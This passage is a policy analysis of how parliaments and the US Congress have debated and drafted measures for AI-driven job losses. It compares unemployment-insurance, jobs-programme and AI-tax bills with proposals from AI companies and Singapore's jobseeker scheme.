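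Proposals for AI carry the same risk. Ramzanali prepares for a financial crash caused by too much investment in AI, and treats mass job losses as a different crisis. He proposes turning unwanted data centres into a public computing service, which could be useful if AI companies failed. It would be irrelevant if they succeeded and replaced millions of workers, because their data centres would be in full use. His proposal to expand unemployment insurance would help in both cases.

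The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends improving the general response to economic shocks. Its example of a targeted policy is a wage or training subsidy for radiologists, which would waste money if AI turned out not to threaten their jobs. Lawmakers could make a similar mistake by writing a programme for young workers and then finding that mid-career workers needed it more.

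A general bill can still make the wrong assumption about how long people will need help. The Wyden and Bennet bill would suit a recession, when most people eventually return to work. If AI removed jobs permanently, many people would use up even its longer benefits, and a slow rise in unemployment might not activate its triggers for decades. Drafters could prepare a separate bill with several years of income support or retraining, which Congress could take up if the jobs did not return. It would cost more and probably face stronger opposition, so drafters should look for its weak points before anyone needs it.

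## What legislatures have debated and drafted for AI job losses

By December 2026, some members of Congress had written bills specifically for AI job losses, a few of which would pay displaced workers directly. Politicians in most other countries had not written such bills. When they discussed AI and work at all, they talked mainly about investment.

### What parliaments talk about

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched in each language for words connected with AI and automation and found 19,411 speeches. They then used an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to select the 5,317 that linked AI to work. They also used it to record whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and to note up to two proposed responses. The model's instructions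 did not include the speaker's party.

To check the model, one researcher labelled 538 speeches by hand. The model's labels matched the researcher's on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8 per cent of cases. A second person labelled 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 85.8 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.95 in the first test and 0.68 in the second. The labels are good enough for broad comparisons, but the analysis excludes any speech that the first search missed.

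Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to nearly 0.6 per cent in early 2026. The table shows what the speakers proposed.

| Response | Examples | Share of proposed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Help for firms that adopt AI, computing infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Workplace safeguards, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% |
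| Training | Retraining, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

Compensation came up only 125 times, and over a third of those mentions concerned shorter working hours. That leaves about 80 mentions of income support in 40 months, or two a month across all 33 parliaments. Coding errors are unlikely to explain such a low figure. Even if 1 per cent of the other mentions belonged under compensation, its share would rise only to 3.3 per cent.

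The definitions probably matter more. Chueri and Törnberg classify as regulation a tax meant to discourage firms from replacing workers, even if the money would go to the unemployed. A living allowance for people in retraining could easily be counted as training. The 2.3 per cent figure therefore somewhat understates interest in redistribution.

Parties raised the subject about equally often but described it very differently. Radical-left speakers called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view. Among liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right, 80 to 86 per cent mentioned an opportunity and about a third mentioned a threat. Social democrats mentioned both about equally, but on balance preferred enabling AI to restricting it. The radical right's optimism is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation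 are more likely to vote for such parties.

Governing parties were also more optimistic than opposition parties, after allowing for ideology, country and year. This could lengthen the recognition lag. In a parliamentary system the government usually has to propose a relief law, and ministers who have promoted AI as a source of growth may be slow to admit that people are losing jobs to it. American presidents have been similarly reluctant to acknowledge recessions.

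Speeches are a poor guide to how members would vote in an emergency. In 2019 hardly anyone in Congress was proposing to send $1,200 to most American adults, yet the Senate unanimously approved such payments in March 2020. The study covers debates in full sittings, mostly of lower houses, so it also misses the committees where members do much of their bargaining. It is more useful for judging how legislatures would respond to a gradual shock, because it records what politicians propose under little pressure. At present they propose investment, rules and training, and a slow rise in job losses might not change that for years.

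### Bills about data and training

Congress began with equally cautious bills. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, reviews six bills introduced between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026. The bills mainly aim to collect better data and support training.

One of the six, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would make certain companies and federal agencies report regularly on how AI affects their hiring and layoffs. The Labor Department would have to publish the results, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). Another of the six would give employers a tax credit for 30 per cent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 a year for each employee. The credit would help people who still have a job, mainly those whose employer wants to keep them.

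GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI or predict which workers will lose their jobs. It also questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI advanced faster than earlier technologies. The missing measures it identifies include stronger unemployment insurance, policies that can expand as job losses grow, and plans for a drastic change in the labour market.

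Members of Congress continued to introduce modest bills after GovAI's cut-off date. In June 2026, two Republicans and a Democrat proposed modernising federal labour surveys (Office of Senator Young, *Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, 2026). Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026) would set up a national board to support training. A bill promoted by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would let more people keep unemployment benefits while starting a business. Better data could shorten the recognition lag, but none of the three bills would give most people who lose their jobs a new source of income.

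### Four larger proposals

Four proposals from 2026 go further. All their lead sponsors are Democrats.

| Proposal | Measure | Trigger | Funding | Sponsors | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz's employment response | Federal agencies give priority to jobs when they make grants, loans and rules | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | None described | Senator Brian Schatz | Announced as a plan |
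| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Grants to create full-time jobs in public services | Tax applies at any unemployment rate, but rises once unemployment passes 5% | Tax on AI tokens or AI revenue | Representative Greg Casar and three others | Referred to two House committees, August |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Training, national service jobs and better unemployment benefits | None described | A fund paid for by the AI industry | Senator Mark Kelly | Introduced, September |
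| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Higher and longer unemployment benefits, an allowance for people outside the system, and support during retraining | Benefits lengthen as unemployment rises, with the longest at 8.5% | Federal budget; a separate bill would tax data centres | Senators Ron Wyden, Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren | Draft published, October |

Any bill that has not passed will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January 2027. Democrats will chair the committees, but President Trump will still have a veto.

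Wyden's proposal would do the most to replace lost income. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls it draft legislation, although some news reports described it as introduced. The text of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) still has blanks for the bill number and committee.

Much of the draft repeats Wyden's earlier plan to overhaul unemployment insurance, including its minimum standards for the length and size of state benefits. Each state's maximum weekly benefit would have to be at least two-thirds of its average weekly wage. The main addition is a programme called Transition Wages, which would support displaced workers for up to 26 more weeks while they retrain. Blake also cites a report that support could last up to two years in total. Those two years could consist of 26 weeks of regular benefits,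 52 of extended benefits and 26 of Transition Wages, but the full 52 weeks of extended benefits would be available only when unemployment was very high.

Wyden would raise money by imposing a separate tax on data centre operators and removing some of their tax breaks. Keeping the tax out of the benefits bill could save time, because Congress could pay benefits first and argue about the tax later, as it did in 2020, when it borrowed the money. But a permanent benefit with no tax to fund it is hard to pass under reconciliation.

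Casar's bill would create jobs instead of paying benefits. Large AI companies would pay tax on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens (small units of text) their models process, whichever tax was larger. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives the starting rates as 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue. A new Work Protection Administration would use the money for grants to states, cities, tribes, charities and others that hired people for work such as building homes or caring for children. The jobs would have to be full-time and include health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA.

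Tax rates would depend on U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none. U-4 therefore counts some displaced workers whom the usual unemployment rate leaves out, but not those who retire early or stop wanting a job.

The tax might raise too little to pay for enough public jobs. For every $100 billion of taxable AI revenue, a 3 per cent rate would bring in $3 billion. That would fund 50,000 jobs if each cost $60,000 a year including benefits, but a rise of one percentage point in unemployment puts about 1.7 million Americans out of work. Higher rates would raise more, but an AI industry crash could shrink the fund just as unemployment rose.

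Kelly's bill would draw on an "AI Horizon Fund", which his office had described in a policy plan a year before he introduced the bill. In statements collected in the Office of Senator Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), supporters mention apprenticeships, help for new businesses, and more national service jobs for young people. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, praised the bill's "admirably detailed revenue proposals". It also has union support, including from the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, who spoke at the 2024 Republican convention. Endorsements can help a bill attract votes, but people a sponsor invites to comment are unlikely to point out its weaknesses.

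Schatz's plan has the clearest trigger but offers the least to a newly unemployed worker. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* describes an "automatic, whole of government response" in which agencies would have to put employment first, but the trigger would not start a payment to anyone. The trigger, two quarters of unemployment above 5.5 per cent, would also be slow. In the recession that began in December 2007, quarterly unemployment first exceeded that level in the third quarter of 2008, so the response would not have started until January 2009. Schatz planned a second bill that would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits.

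NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counts roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to AI. Their sponsors mostly agree that the industry should pay, but they disagree on what to tax. Casar would tax tokens or revenue, Schatz would tax revenue, and Wyden would tax data centres. Warren has called for a tax based partly on data centres' electricity use. Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. His bill went to the Finance Committee on 18 June (FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026)). Democrats could spend months choosing among these taxes before they start negotiating with Republicans.

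Blake cites an October poll in which nearly 80 per cent of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. That concern may not lead to agreement on policy, because people who share it can still disagree about who should get help and who should pay for it.

### Proposals from AI companies and a candidate

AI companies have also published plans. In October 2025, Anthropic grouped policy ideas by how severe the disruption might be. It listed training grants and changes to tax incentives as useful in almost any future. For moderate job losses, it added a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for AI and a tax on computing or tokens. For faster change, it listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI and new kinds of taxes. Anthropic offered these as ideas for research and debate, so Congress could not adopt them as they stand.

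In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, a shift in taxation from labour towards capital, and extra unemployment benefits and cash aid that would start automatically when measures of job loss crossed a threshold. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an AI Dividend, which would pay the public directly from the gains from AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a financial interest in how Congress responds. A token tax would fall on them directly, while a general tax on consumption would spread the cost across the economy. Training programmes might buy their products. A generous plan could also improve a company's reputation or weaken demands to restrict AI. These interests don't make the ideas wrong, and Anthropic did include a tax that it would have to pay, but listing a tax as an option doesn't commit the company to supporting it.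 Osmonbekov reports that neither company replied when Fortune asked whether they supported the taxes now before Congress.

Companies have also spent money on elections. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Bores because of his work on AI safety law, not because of his proposed dividend. A legislator who supported an AI tax might reasonably expect similar opposition.

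### What states and Singapore have done

American states have concentrated on measuring job losses from AI, as California does with its unemployment tracker. In March 2025, New York began asking employers to state on their mass-layoff notices whether automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices said it was. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but employers also had little reason to report it if it had.

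States could improve unemployment benefits without waiting for Congress, but nearly all of them must balance their budgets, so they would struggle to pay for large increases during a downturn. If only one state taxed AI, companies might also move their business elsewhere.

Chueri and Törnberg found that the parliaments of Singapore and Taiwan discussed AI and work more than any others. Singapore has no unemployment insurance, but in August 2024 the government announced payments of up to S$6,000 over six months for lower- and middle-income people who lost their jobs involuntarily and who look for work or train. Ministers had first raised the idea in 2023, and applications opened in April 2025, eight months after the announcement.

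Singapore's scheme, which was not a response to AI, took about two years from first suggestion to first application, even though the government had an overwhelming majority and faced little opposition. That is quick for a lasting benefit. Officials kept the scheme simple by fixing the maximum payments in advance and not asking why an employer had cut the job.

### General or AI-specific help

Martha Gimbel, an economist who runs Yale University's Budget Lab, favours stronger general unemployment insurance over a programme built around AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* similarly aims to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason". Such a system would be useful even if AI caused few job losses, and claimants would not have to prove what had put them out of work.

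An invented example shows why proof is a problem. Suppose a million people lose their jobs, 200,000 of them because of AI. An agency correctly approves 70 per cent of the AI cases and wrongly approves 10 per cent of the others.

| Actual cause | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 140,000 | 60,000 |
| Something else | 80,000 | 720,000 |

Even though the agency decides nearly nine cases in ten correctly, more than a third of the people who receive help were not displaced by AI, and 60,000 people who were displaced by AI get nothing. Real decisions could be less accurate, because many layoffs have several causes.

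Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require policies beyond unemployment insurance, which helps people between similar jobs. A translator or programmer whose occupation is disappearing may need a long course and an income while taking it. Offering both to every unemployed person, including many who would not need them, would cost far more than limiting them to workers displaced by AI. Tying the aid to AI also gives supporters a simple argument for taxing the industry.

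Monroe objects only to relying on unemployment insurance by itself, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Wyden's draft combines both approaches. Its regular and extended benefits would cover job losses from any cause, while Transition Wages would go to a narrower group. The Senate Finance Committee describes that group as people displaced by AI disruption, while Blake describes it as people displaced by technological change more generally. Blake's broader test would be easier to apply, but officials would still have to decide whether technology had caused each job loss.

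Congress could avoid having to decide whether AI caused a job loss by offering retraining support to anyone still out of work after, say, six months. Time out of work is easy to verify, and most people who needed only short-term help would have found a job by then. But someone who knew on the first day that their occupation was finished would have to wait to start a course. Waiving the wait for people caught in mass layoffs would help some of these workers without requiring proof about AI.

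### What Congress could pass quickly

Congress could pass part of Wyden's draft within weeks in a severe shock. The sections that lengthen extended benefits and have the federal government pay their full cost would change a programme that states already run. Congress could copy those sections into a temporary relief bill and leave the rest for later. The bill would resemble many past recession laws and would not require a new agency or a definition of AI displacement.

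The minimum standards for state benefits would take longer. The draft makes them a condition of the federal tax credit for employers, so each state would have to make its own rules comply. It gives states until 1 January 2028, 14 months after Wyden published the text. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, states would have about six months, so Congress would probably need to set a later date.

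The allowance for people outside unemployment insurance falls between these two. States gained experience from the similar programme of 2020. But under the 2025 version of Wyden's plan, applicants would need an income below a limit, according to the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). Unemployment agencies do not normally hold tax returns, so if the new version keeps this test, they would have to get them from the tax authority or trust applicants at first and check later. The 2025 version would also pay more to self-employed people with documented earnings when unemployment is above 7.5 per cent, which would add a calculation for each claimant.

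Transition Wages would need a workable way to determine who has been displaced, and enough places on suitable courses. The federal training programme for displaced workers is far too small for a large shock. If people could receive the money only while enrolled, those who couldn't get a place on a course would go without it.

Casar's jobs programme would probably take more than a year to pay its first workers. The Treasury would have to write rules for a new kind of tax, and the Labor Department would have to set up an agency and run a grant competition. Part of the tax would not start until a year after enactment, according to PRIA. According to the Office of Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), companies that used freely available AI models would owe tax only if they used them to cut labour costs. This would bring back the problem of proving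 why a firm had cut jobs. The Civil Works Administration avoided such delays in 1933 by using existing money and organisations. Congress could speed up Casar's programme by lending it money before the tax came in and sending the first grants through existing programmes.

Some programmes in Kelly's bill could start sooner than others. A simple increase in unemployment benefits could begin quickly, while new apprenticeships and national service jobs would need employers, supervisors and steady funding. Schatz's plan would first need a full text specifying what each agency must do and which payments, if any, would follow.

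Congress has not hurried to pass bills to collect data either, although they look easier to enact because they are cheap, have support from both parties and rely on existing agencies. The bipartisan bill that Senator Banks introduced in December 2025 was still pending at the end of July.

Congress could add some of these measures to a larger bill, such as the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override some state AI laws. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, the draft would also make employers disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff and estimate what share of the job losses it caused. Disclosure alone would not replace lost wages, but Democrats could ask for longer unemployment benefits in return for their votes.
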